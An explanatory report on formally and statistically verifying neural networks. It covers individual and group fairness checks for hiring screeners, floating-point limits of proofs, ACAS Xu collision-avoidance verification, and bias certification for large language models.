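| 4 to 7 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | Undecided |
| 4 to just under 5 | 0 to just under 1 | 0 | Fair (rejects both) |
| 5 to just under 6 | 1 to just under 2 | 0 to just under 1 | Unfair (selects only the man) |
| 6 to 7 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | Fair (selects both) |

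The verifier has proved that the toy model is fair over 90% of the range and unfair over the other 10%. One counterexample is at 5.5 years, where h is 1.5 for a man and 0.5 for a woman, so the model selects him and rejects her.

Splitting at exactly 5 and 6 was convenient, but a tool that keeps halving the range from 4 to 7 never splits at either number. After ten halvings, it still has two undecided intervals, each about 0.003 years wide and together 0.06% of the full range. FairQuant therefore reports three percentages: proved fair, proved unfair and undecided. The true fair share is at least the first percentage.

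A share of the range is also different from a share of applicants. If 60 of 200 women have between 5 and 6 years of experience, the toy model treats 30% of the women unfairly, not 10%. Kim and colleagues' basic calculation assumes that people are spread evenly over the range, although they say it can account for a different distribution.

Deleting a from the formula fixes the toy model and leaves h = max(0, x − 4). The model now does the same calculation for a man and a woman with the same experience, so its decision cannot differ between them. Interval bounds prove this after one split, at 5 years of experience. Below 5 years, both values of h are under 1, and from 5 years up, both are at least 1.

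Without that split, the interval method would have returned "undecided" for a model that is perfectly fair. Over the full range, each applicant's h runs from 0 to 6. The method calculates the two intervals separately, so it does not use the fact that both applicants have the same x.

### Why the number of cases explodes

A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its total. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which is easy to check. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. A fairness check involves two copies of the model, which doubles the number of units.

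Bounds eliminate many of these combinations. In the toy example, the unit is on for every applicant with 7 to 10 years of experience, so that range has only one case. But no known method eliminates enough combinations to make verification fast for every network. Verifying common properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast could also be used to solve a huge family of other hard problems quickly.

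One set of test problems in the 2025 competition consists of ReLU networks, each built from a logical formula with up to 100 yes-or-no variables. One half of each network evaluates the formula, and the other half detects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. Determining whether the network can produce a certain output therefore means determining whether any combination of yes-or-no values makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem.

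NP-hardness describes the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and that the best solvers for mixed-integer programming (described below) have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. An auditor can't tell from a model's size alone whether a verifier will finish, so a trial run is more informative than a theoretical estimate.

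### How real tools search

Satisfiability solvers search for a counterexample by checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. In the toy example, one possibility is that the screener selects the man and rejects the woman. That requires x − 4 ≥ 1 and x − 5 < 1, which both hold when x is at least 5 and below 6, so any x in that range is a counterexample. The opposite possibility requires x to be below 5 and at least 6, which is impossible. After the repair, both possibilities are contradictory, which proves the property without splitting the range. In a larger network, the solver provisionally sets certain units to on or off and works out the consequences. When a combination of settings leads to a contradiction, the solver records it and never tries it again. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, combines this kind of learning with bounds on the network's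 values.

Mixed-integer programming turns the question into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable b, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's total z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four inequalities reproduce h = max(0, z) exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U × b, h ≤ z − L × (1 − b)

When b is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. When b is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. The solver can then look for the largest possible gap between two applicants' scores, which is 1 for the original toy model.

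*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues) uses this approach to find the largest gap in a model's output between any two people who count as similar under a chosen measure. The solver gives an upper and a lower limit on this gap at every step, so an auditor who will accept a gap of 0.10 can stop as soon as the upper limit falls to 0.10. Where a unit uses a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, the method encloses the curve between straight segments. The upper limit remains valid but may be higher than the true gap.

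Abstract interpretation follows a whole set of inputs through the network inside a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain every possible value. The intervals in the toy example are the simplest such shape, but their bounds can be very loose. Suppose a network subtracts one unit from another, and both always equal x, which ranges from 0 to 10. The result is always 0, but treating the units as two separate intervals gives a range from −10 to 10. More elaborate shapes, such as the zonotopes that the tool PyRAT uses, capture some relations between values and give tighter bounds, but they require more computation.

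Bound propagation with branch and bound encloses each unit's output between straight lines and carries those bounds through the layers. In the toy's unit for a man, z runs from −4 to 6 over the full range of inputs, so the upper line rises from h = 0 at z = −4 to h = 6 at z = 6. At z = 0 this line allows h to be as high as 2.4, although the true value is 0. If such errors make the bounds too loose to decide whether the property holds, the verifier branches, either by splitting the range of inputs or by treating a unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. h is exactly z when the unit is on and exactly 0 when it is off, so the on/off split removes that unit's error. The verifier sets aside every branch in which the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the others.

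Kaulen and colleagues found that the best tools were converging on this last method, run on graphics processors. According to Manino and colleagues, the strongest verifiers can check robustness in networks with more than a million units, but going beyond a few million remains difficult. Those figures are a poor guide to fairness checks, because a robustness check covers only inputs close to one example, as Kim and colleagues stress, while a fairness check has to cover every applicant the specification allows.

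### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers prove their results for a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the model in use computes a slightly different function from the one verified.

Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never falls as x rises. Manino and colleagues show that in the common 32-bit format it does fall, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is larger by 0.000003. The order of operations can also change the result. In an example from Szász and colleagues, a computer using 64-bit arithmetic, rounding down and working from left to right, gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, so even a screener that ignores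 sex could score two identical applications slightly differently.

How much this matters depends on whether someone has designed the model to exploit it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a robustness checker whose own code had been formally verified. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none for the changes of 0.14 to 0.3 that the usual tests allow.

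Murray then altered the models by adding numbers in the millions inside the network and subtracting their effect afterwards. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors on a computer. One altered model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the checker certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The counts of false certificates for the other two models were 204 and 370.

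Szász and colleagues built a network to fool verifiers, with a hidden unit that detects which number format the computer uses. It classified 98.11% of images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. None of the eight verifiers they tested caught it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that verifiers ignoring rounding offer no guarantee against a malicious model.

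If the screener's developer is honest, rounding is a minor worry that affects only applicants who score almost exactly at the threshold, but it is a serious one if the developer has a reason to deceive the auditor. Either way, the audit report should record the number format, software and hardware that the proof assumes.

Murray's own checker includes rounding in the proof, and doing so lost few certificates on most of the models in the study. A more ambitious remedy is to verify the actual program code, but general-purpose tools for this are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right 11% of the time, wrong 3%, and inconclusive otherwise.

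Rounding also affects counterexamples. The 2025 competition's organisers found some that violated the property on one machine but not on another. A developer accused of a violation can reasonably ask the auditor to reproduce it on the system that customers will use.

### What else lies outside the proof

A model works with numbers, so someone has to decide how to represent each applicant numerically. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut, letting a yes-or-no answer take any value from 0 to 1 because that is easier to verify. If a verifier treated sex this way in the toy example, it could return a counterexample with a = 0.5, which describes no applicant in the data. A proof over the wider range would still be valid, since that range includes 0 and 1. An auditor should therefore translate every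 counterexample back into a real application before reporting it.

The proof usually applies to a copy of the model converted to a standard file format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified, and the format has no precise mathematical definition. Running the original and the copy on the same applications can expose a bad conversion, but it can miss errors that appear only on other applications.

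Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs themselves. Some tools now produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much smaller program can check, so the auditor has to trust only the small checker instead of the whole verifier. Marabou produces such certificates, and researchers have written a separate checker for them that uses exact arithmetic, although it runs more slowly. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every entrant. A regulator could also use a certificate to check a developer's result without repeating the search.

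A checker cannot determine whether the specification was the right one. The proof for the toy model covers 0 to 10 years of experience, so it does not apply to someone with 12. It also does not cover how the employer measures experience. If x counts only the years since an applicant's last career break, the repaired model will reject many experienced women who have taken one, and the proof that it ignores sex will still be correct.

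## Proving fairness for individuals and for groups

Verifiers can prove two main kinds of fairness. An individual-fairness proof compares pairs of applicants and shows that the model treats similar ones similarly. A group-fairness proof compares rates, such as the shares of men and women whom the model selects. An auditor has to know which kind a proof covers, because a model can provably satisfy one and violate the other.

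### Comparing two copies of a model

The strictest common form of individual fairness requires that changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision. The verifier therefore gives two copies of the model the same qualifications and experience but different sexes, and searches for a case where their decisions differ.

Extending an ordinary robustness check to cover every applicant can't replace this search, because the check would then test whether the model gives everyone the same decision. Any useful screener would fail that test, since it has to give different decisions to different applicants.

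Kim and colleagues illustrate their tool FairQuant with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, and it selects anyone whose output is above 0. There are 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in sex. FairQuant works through them like this:

1. It bounds the outputs for all the women and all the men. The women's outputs lie between −0.2 and 2.64 and the men's between −0.8 and 2.37. Both ranges include 0, so the result is undecided.
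2. It picks an input to split by multiplying each input's estimated influence on the output by the width of its range. This gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so it splits the interview score.
3. It recalculates the bounds for scores of 4 and 5. The women's outputs now lie between 1.49 and 2.65 and the men's between 1.00 and 2.36. The network selects all of them, so these 12 pairs are provably fair, which is 40% of the total.
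4. It splits the remaining scores and proves the 6 pairs with a score of 3 fair, which brings the certified share to 60%. It then continues with scores of 1 and 2.

The last group contains a counterexample. When a woman and a man both have an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the network selects the woman and rejects the man.

For larger networks, there are too many possible applicants to split completely, so FairQuant limits the splitting. After halving the range 15 times, it tests up to 10 random pairs from the remaining piece. If one is a counterexample, it records the pair and leaves the whole piece undecided. Otherwise it keeps splitting, up to a total of 20 halvings, when each piece is about a millionth of the full range.

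Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks on a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory:

| Data and protected attribute | Inputs | Networks | Hidden units | Proved fair | Undecided | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 8 | 18 to 300 | 84% to 96% | 4% to 16% | 0.4 to 71 seconds |
| German credit, age | 20 | 5 | 9 to 124 | 33% to 99.8% | 0.2% to 67% | 0.3 to 32 seconds |
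| Adult income, sex | 13 | 12 | 10 to 200 | 19% to 91% | 9% to 81% | 0.9 seconds to 8 minutes |
| COMPAS, race | 6 | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 97% to 98% | None | 0.01 to 101 seconds |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so none would meet a strict requirement that sex, age or race never change a decision. An auditor who wants to accept a network that meets this requirement for less than 100% of individuals has to set the minimum percentage beforehand.

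A developer can truthfully report that 0% of a network was "proved unfair" even when FairQuant has found many violations in it. That share was 0% for the bank, credit and income networks, although FairQuant found as many as 71,012 counterexamples in one income network. FairQuant counts a piece as unfair only if every pair in it is a counterexample, so known violations ended up in the undecided share.

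The number of inputs seems to limit the method more than the number of units. FairQuant completely resolved a network with 10,000 hidden units and 6 inputs in under two minutes, but left 81% of the range undecided for a network with 128 units and 13 inputs.

### How earlier and later tools compare

Earlier tools could handle only small networks. According to Kim and colleagues, the tool Libra took several hours on a network with 20 hidden units. *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) already calculated a minimum fair share, but its experiments stopped at about 250 units.

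Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant mainly with Fairify, which divides the input range into fixed pieces in advance and passes each one to a satisfiability solver. Within about half an hour per network, Fairify certified less than 1% of the range for every income network and found counterexamples in 20 of the 32 networks. The comparison somewhat favors FairQuant, since Fairify's designers did not build it to measure what share of the range is fair. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples within seconds when the researchers merged two copies of a network into one, but it stopped after finding them and could not show how common they were. Finding a counterexample would be enough for an auditor whose criterion allows no violations.

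Newer work extends the two-copy method. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) builds a dual network for each pair and runs it on actual inputs, then solves for other inputs that would take a different path through the calculation. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) examines sets larger than pairs, because a model with several protected attributes may treat otherwise identical people in more than two distinct ways. A complete proof that no pair violates the requirement also rules out violations in larger sets.

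*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) estimates the share of inputs that violate a fairness property in models built from many decision trees. Most earlier work of this kind covered neural networks. An auditor can't assume that a tool for one type of model works on another.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that a proof or a counterexample does not improve the model, so it trains a network to be certifiably fair from the start. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the related problem of repairing a network with a guarantee.

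### When similar people are not identical

Requiring equal treatment only for identical applicants is a weak protection. A model could pass while giving a woman with 6.0 years of experience a far lower score than a man with 6.1. Benussi and colleagues use a broader definition, with a measure d of how different two people are:

if d(x′, x″) ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ

Here ε is the largest distance at which two people still count as similar, and δ is the largest gap allowed between their outputs. The distance measure can give sex zero weight, so people who differ only in sex are at distance 0.

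The toy screener from the previous section scores applicants with h = max(0, x − 4 − a), where x is years of experience and a is sex. Suppose two applicants count as similar if their experience differs by at most half a year. The scores of two similar applicants can then differ by up to 1.5, of which 1 comes from sex and 0.5 from experience. Removing a from the formula reduces the largest gap to 0.5. If the auditor allows a gap of up to 1, the original model fails and the repaired model passes.

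The definition compares scores because almost any screener would fail a test that compared decisions. Wherever the threshold lies, people just above and just below it are similar but get different decisions. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* uses a version that takes the model's confidence into account, so borderline cases do not automatically count as violations.

Benussi and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units and limited the solver to three minutes. The networks predicted income, credit risk, payment defaults or violent crime. They did not receive the main sensitive features, but proxies for those features remained. For people who differed by 0.25 on the chosen measure, the bound on the gap in predicted probability exceeded 0.5, which is enough to put similar people in different classes.

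### Calculating selection rates from a population model

A group-fairness proof needs a population model, which describes how likely each kind of applicant is. For the toy screener, the population model could treat every amount of experience from 0 to 10 years as equally likely, for both men and women. Without a population model, the verifier can determine which applicants the screener would select but not how common they are.

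The verifier can then turn the bounds from the previous section into selection rates. The original toy model selects everyone with 7 to 10 years of experience and rejects everyone with less than 4. This alone shows that it selects between 30% and 60% of each sex, so the impact ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. Splitting the range from 4 to 7 years at 5 and 6 gives selection rates of exactly 50% for men and 40% for women, a ratio of 0.80.

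*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) describes FairSquare, a tool that automatically calculates a model's selection rate. It uses a solver to find a box of inputs, meaning a range of values for each input, in which the model selects everyone. It adds the box's probability to a running total, excludes the box and searches for another. The total is a lower limit on the selection rate. Doing the same for rejected applicants gives an upper limit, and the two limits converge on the exact value.

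An evaluation of FairSquare covered 13 small models that predict income, each paired with three population models. A model counted as fair if women's rate of favourable predictions exceeded 85% of men's. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 cases, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. It could not settle any case involving the largest neural network, which had only three inputs and two hidden units. For one model with six inputs, it reached the time limit having shown only that the ratio of women's rate to men's was between 0.09 and 3.03.

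Group fairness is harder to verify exactly than individual fairness because the verifier has to weigh all the inputs that lead to selection, not just find one bad pair. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes that this is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting every solution to a logical problem for which even finding one can be difficult. Its method repeatedly splits the input range and tightens the bounds on each probability, so group-fairness checks can use the techniques that made other neural network verifiers faster.

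Justicia, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel, instead treats the question as a stochastic satisfiability problem, which means calculating the probability that a logical formula is true when some of its yes-or-no variables are random. For a screener, the formula would describe which applicants the model selects, and the random variables would describe the applicants. If the assumed probabilities treat qualifications as independent when they are not, the answer can be exact but still wrong about real applicants. Graphical models help by representing such dependencies, and the same researchers used them in later work, which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites alongside Justicia.

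### Statistical guarantees with very small error rates

In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) gave up absolute certainty to handle larger models. Their tool, VeriFair, generates random applicants from the population model, runs the classifier on them and counts the selections. It does not require access to the classifier's weights.

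The guarantee comes from inequalities that limit how far an estimate can stray from the truth. In the simplest version, the chance that a selection rate estimated from n applicants is wrong by more than ε is at most

2 × exp(−2nε²)

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the original toy model's impact ratio, which is actually 0.80, reaches 0.85. By this formula, simulating about 12,000 applicants of each sex keeps the risk of a wrong answer below 5%, and simulating about 67,000 of each keeps it below one in ten billion. VeriFair uses a related inequality that remains valid when the number of simulated applicants isn't fixed in advance.

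VeriFair settled all 39 FairSquare cases within 200 seconds each, with an error probability of at most one in ten billion, while FairSquare ran out of time on four in this comparison. Bastani and colleagues then tested a pair of networks with 16 million parameters in total, one to generate drawings and one to recognise dogs among them. VeriFair checked whether the classifier recognised dogs drawn outside the United States nearly as often as those drawn by Americans. After about ten minutes and 28,000 generated drawings, it found that the classifier failed this test, with the same bound on the error probability.

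VeriFair is slow, and may not finish, when the true value is very close to the limit. The classifier recognised the foreign drawings about 59% as often as the American ones. With the limit set at 60%, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 59% it had produced no answer after 96 hours. The original toy model's ratio is exactly 0.80, so no number of simulated applicants would show whether it meets the four-fifths rule. An audit plan should therefore set a maximum running time.

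| Tool or method | What it can establish | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| FairQuant | The minimum share of the input range where the protected attribute never changes the decision | Certain |
| Benussi and colleagues' method | A limit on the gap in output between any two similar people | Certain, for the chosen measure of similarity |
| FairSquare, Justicia, branch and bound | Whether groups' selection rates meet a limit | Certain, for the assumed population |
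| VeriFair | Whether groups' selection rates meet a limit | Statistical confidence, for the assumed population |

The result holds only for the assumed population, and in practice this limit matters more than the difference between certainty and a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. That figure accounts only for unlucky sampling in the simulation, not for the far greater risk that the simulated applicants are unlike the real ones.

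### How one proof can succeed while the other fails

The repaired toy screener selects anyone with at least five years of experience. Suppose men's experience is still spread evenly from 0 to 10 years but women's only from 0 to 8, perhaps because more of them have taken career breaks. The model provably ignores sex, yet it selects 50% of men and only 37.5% of women (the 3 years out of 8 above the threshold). The impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

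Removing sex from the model's inputs helped these women. The original model required six years of experience from women and would have selected only 25% of them, for a ratio of 0.50. But experience is now a proxy for sex, and proving that the model ignores sex doesn't rule this out.

*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposes measures to distinguish the two problems. The method calculates the exact regions of inputs that a network accepts for each group. One measure is the share of people who would receive a different decision if only their group changed. Another, called net preference, applies one group's acceptance rule to both populations and compares the resulting rates.

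| | Original model, everyone's experience from 0 to 10 years | Repaired model, women's experience from 0 to 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Men whom the model would reject if recorded as women | 10% | None |
| Net preference for men | None | 12.5 percentage points |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The original model uses sex directly, while the repaired one relies on a difference between the populations. An auditor who saw only the impact ratios would miss this and think the two models had much the same problem.

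The computation this method needs grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 11 continuous inputs and 10 steps for each, it has to consider 10¹¹ regions. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues also offer a simpler measure that needs no population data because it compares only the sizes of the accepted regions. The two measures rated the same model as fairest in 11 of 16 trials, so the simpler one would have misled an auditor in the other 5.

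Albarghouthi and colleagues found the same conflict in models trained on real data. None of their decision trees uses sex as an input, yet several failed the group requirement. They also describe a simple hiring program that doesn't use ethnicity but relies heavily on college rankings. In their population model, minority applicants attend colleges ranked five places lower, and the program misses the minimum of 0.9 for the ratio of minority to majority hiring rates. Giving experience five times as much weight makes it pass. The employer would still have to check whether the new weights lead to better hires, because the proof doesn't show that.

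A model can also pass the group test by using sex. If the toy screener required five years of experience from men and four from the women in the second example, it would select exactly half of each group. But sex would then decide the outcome for everyone with between four and five years. Albarghouthi and colleagues built two such models by adjusting the decisions in favour of women. Both passed the group requirement under all three population models and lost at most three percentage points of accuracy, but neither could be proved individually fair in the strict sense.

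### Deciding which differences are legitimate

A developer could reply that the repaired toy model is fair because experience matters for the job. Path-specific causal fairness lets an auditor put that argument into the specification. It forbids sex from affecting the decision directly but allows it to affect the decision through "mediators", inputs that someone has judged relevant to the job.

The choice of mediators can change whether a classifier is found fair. Bastani and colleagues checked three of the income classifiers with years of education allowed as a mediator, and VeriFair found all three fair. With the same population model, two of the three had failed the test of equal selection rates. For the toy screener, an auditor might accept total years of relevant experience as a mediator but reject years since the last career break. The verifier can't make that judgment, so the audit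 report should state who made it and why.

Auditors can also deal with proxies by using a broader measure of similarity. Suppose experts decide that a gap of up to two years in experience is mostly due to career breaks and has little to do with ability. Two applicants with that gap then count as similar, but the repaired toy model's scores for them can differ by 2, so the model fails if the auditor allows a difference of only 1.

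Benussi and colleagues assume a domain expert supplies the measure or software learns it from data. One common method trains a model to predict sex from the other inputs, then largely ignores differences that help predict it. This correctly discounts career breaks, but it may also discount a licence that the job requires if more men than women hold one. Experts can tell these cases apart, though they may disagree or share the employer's prejudices. The developer shouldn't make the choice alone, because a very small ε makes almost any model look fair.

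The choice of groups affects what a proof covers. Kim and colleagues reduced race to "white" and "non-white" in the COMPAS data. A proof using only these two categories could not show whether a model treats Black and Asian defendants differently.

### Impossible applicants

A proof that covers every combination of inputs also covers people who can't exist. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. A model could fail the check because of such an applicant and still treat every real applicant fairly.

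Impossible combinations also distort certified percentages. For one German credit network, the input range contained more than 435 trillion combinations, while the dataset describes 1,000 people. FairQuant certified 58% of that range. An auditor can estimate what share of real applicants the certified part covers by checking how many past applications fall within it.

The specification can exclude impossible people with rules, such as a limit on years of experience for a given age. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* includes such rules in its check. The auditor should first test the rules on real applications, because a rule that seems obvious may exclude someone with an unusual career, and the proof would then not cover that person.

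### When the population model is wrong

The same screener can be provably fair to groups under one population model and provably unfair under another. The smallest decision tree in Albarghouthi and colleagues' tests was provably fair when they assumed that all of a person's characteristics were independent, but provably unfair under both population models that kept the correlations in the data. Assuming independence made the test almost meaningless, since a tree that doesn't use sex can't produce a gap between men and women if nothing else is related to sex.

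Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting the population model to data. For a new hiring screener, those data come from past applicants and have all the gaps and selection effects described earlier. The researchers also say that VeriFair can run on real people as they arrive, but that would be monitoring, not a pre-deployment audit.

An auditor can instead report how wrong the assumption could be before the result changes. If women's experience in the toy example runs from 0 to L years, the repaired model selects (L − 5)/L of them. The impact ratio is at least 0.8 only if L is 8⅓ or more. This threshold is more useful than a pass or fail for one assumed value, because the employer can compare it with the experience of the women who apply.

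Wicker and colleagues build this uncertainty into an individual-fairness certificate. They start with a sample of real people and consider every population within a chosen distance of it. The distance measures how far people's characteristics would have to shift, on average, to turn one population into the other. In the toy example, changing women's range from 0–10 to 0–8 years shifts their experience by one year on average. The certificate puts an upper limit on the average gap in treatment between similar people in any of these populations. This avoids most impossible applicants but still covers future applicants who differ moderately from past ones.

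The method also handles larger networks. Training a network with 32 hidden units to satisfy a guarantee over the whole input range could take 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors, whereas Wicker and colleagues trained networks with up to 4,096 units in under an hour on a laptop. They trained models on Californian census data and chose the distance based on the differences between states. Their certified limits were somewhat loose but held when they applied the models to other states.

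The guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy. On the income data, a network that left out sex was 82.0% accurate, but its certified limit was 1.0, which guarantees nothing. The strictest training reduced the limit to 0.042 but also reduced accuracy to 72.5%. Its effects on group fairness were mixed. It eliminated the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions, but more than tripled the violation of equalized odds, from 0.027 to 0.094.

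The certificate is partly statistical, because a sample never represents a population perfectly. By Wicker and colleagues' formula, a sample of about 740 people is enough to keep that error within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The limit also applies to an average, so a value of 0.042 could mean that everyone faces a tiny gap, or that about 4% of people could get a completely different result from someone similar to them.

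## Safety evidence for controllers and large language models

Formal proofs provide the strongest safety evidence for small networks that control a machine under rules that can be stated numerically. A large language model is far bigger and accepts almost any text, and there is no agreed formal definition of a harmful answer. Most of the evidence about its safety is therefore statistical.

### The ACAS Xu networks

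ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly.

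Testers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not cover every situation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a satisfiability solver for ReLU networks and used it to check ten properties. Two require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The solver proved both for all 42 networks it checked, in about 11 hours of computing. Checking a property about distant, much slower aircraft took four and a half days for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four.

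The solver also found a fault in one network. If the network had just advised a weak left turn and the vertical separation was large, it should have repeated that advice or declared the aircraft clear of conflict. The solver found an input for which the network did neither, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another apparent fault in the networks was actually an error in the property being checked. Katz and colleagues had assumed that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The solver found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers then learned that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Even for a system with five inputs and five outputs, a rule that looked obvious did not describe the behaviour people wanted.

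These proofs cover the advice given to aircraft. They do not show that following it prevents a collision, which depends on how both aircraft then move. Katz and colleagues left that question to later research.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual verification competition still uses ACAS Xu as a test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within a limit of about two minutes. PyRAT, which came third overall, took under three seconds per network for the property about distant, slower aircraft. The 2017 solver needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network it could settle, though some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

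The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on four of the tests:

| Test | Parameters per network | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule over a range of situations | Settled all 186 (139 proofs, 47 counterexamples) |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label after small changes | Proved all 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A picture keeps its label after small changes | Proved 123 of 200 |
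| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep its label | Settled all 1,080 (418 proofs, 662 counterexamples) |

The proofs for the 138-million-parameter network are less impressive than the network's size suggests. Each of the 18 proofs covers only slightly altered versions of one picture, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole ranges of flight situations.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier, but the winning verifier had more trouble with them. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, combine parts of the input using weights that depend on the input. A verifier's approximation errors in one step therefore multiply with those in another.

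Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. This result is hard to evaluate because the benchmark's designers had removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so the test would rarely expose a tool that wrongly answered "true". ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tests, while the winner gave one and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Auditors should therefore prefer proofs with checkable certificates.

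### Why the proofs do not carry over to language models

The sentence classifiers are the systems in the table closest to language models, but their input is a set of 30 numbers that a separate model computes from each sentence. Researchers take a sentence, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human, generate rewordings of it, and draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. The verifier checks that every point in the box gets the same label. The proof doesn't cover the model that computes the numbers, and a rewording that the researchers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

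Researchers have verified narrow properties of somewhat larger language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the first end-to-end verification of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, but only for tiny changes to its input. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers took a model of similar size, replaced its mechanism for handling quotation marks with a short program, and proved several properties of that mechanism over 1,280 fixed prompts. The proofs apply to the altered model, not to GPT-2 itself. Frontier models are vastly larger, and outsiders usually can't get their weights.

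More computing power would not solve the problem of open-ended input to language models, because nobody has a mathematical description that covers every request for help with a weapon and nothing else. ACAS Xu also has infinitely many possible inputs, but each consists of five numbers within known ranges, so a verifier can cover them all with boxes, each defined by a range for every number.

The third obstacle is specifying the desired behaviour formally. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lumos* that the behaviour people want from language models often derives from human ethics, which is not inherently formal. For example, a chemistry explanation that is harmless when given to a student may help a poisoner. Bias is just as hard to define. Under a rule that men and women must always get the same answer, a chatbot would fail for giving them different medical advice, even where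 their medical needs differ.

Even a perfect verifier would probably find a prompt that makes a large language model give a biased answer. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it futile to check whether a model is fair on all inputs, since a model that handles varied prompts will always give a few biased answers. It argues for measuring how often they occur.

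### Statistical certificates

A statistical certificate puts bounds on how often a model fails on prompts from a defined source. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such framework for bias between demographic groups. The auditor defines a distribution of prompt sets, where the prompts within each set differ by the group they mention. The certificate then bounds, at a stated confidence, the probability that the model's answers to a randomly drawn set are unbiased. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

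*Lumos* is a programming language for defining sources of test prompts. To test whether a chatbot becomes harmful over a long conversation, for example, an auditor can link related questions in a network and have the program follow random paths through it. Each path supplies the questions for one conversation. Before Lumos, researchers wrote a separate script for each property they tested, which made their choices hard for others to inspect.

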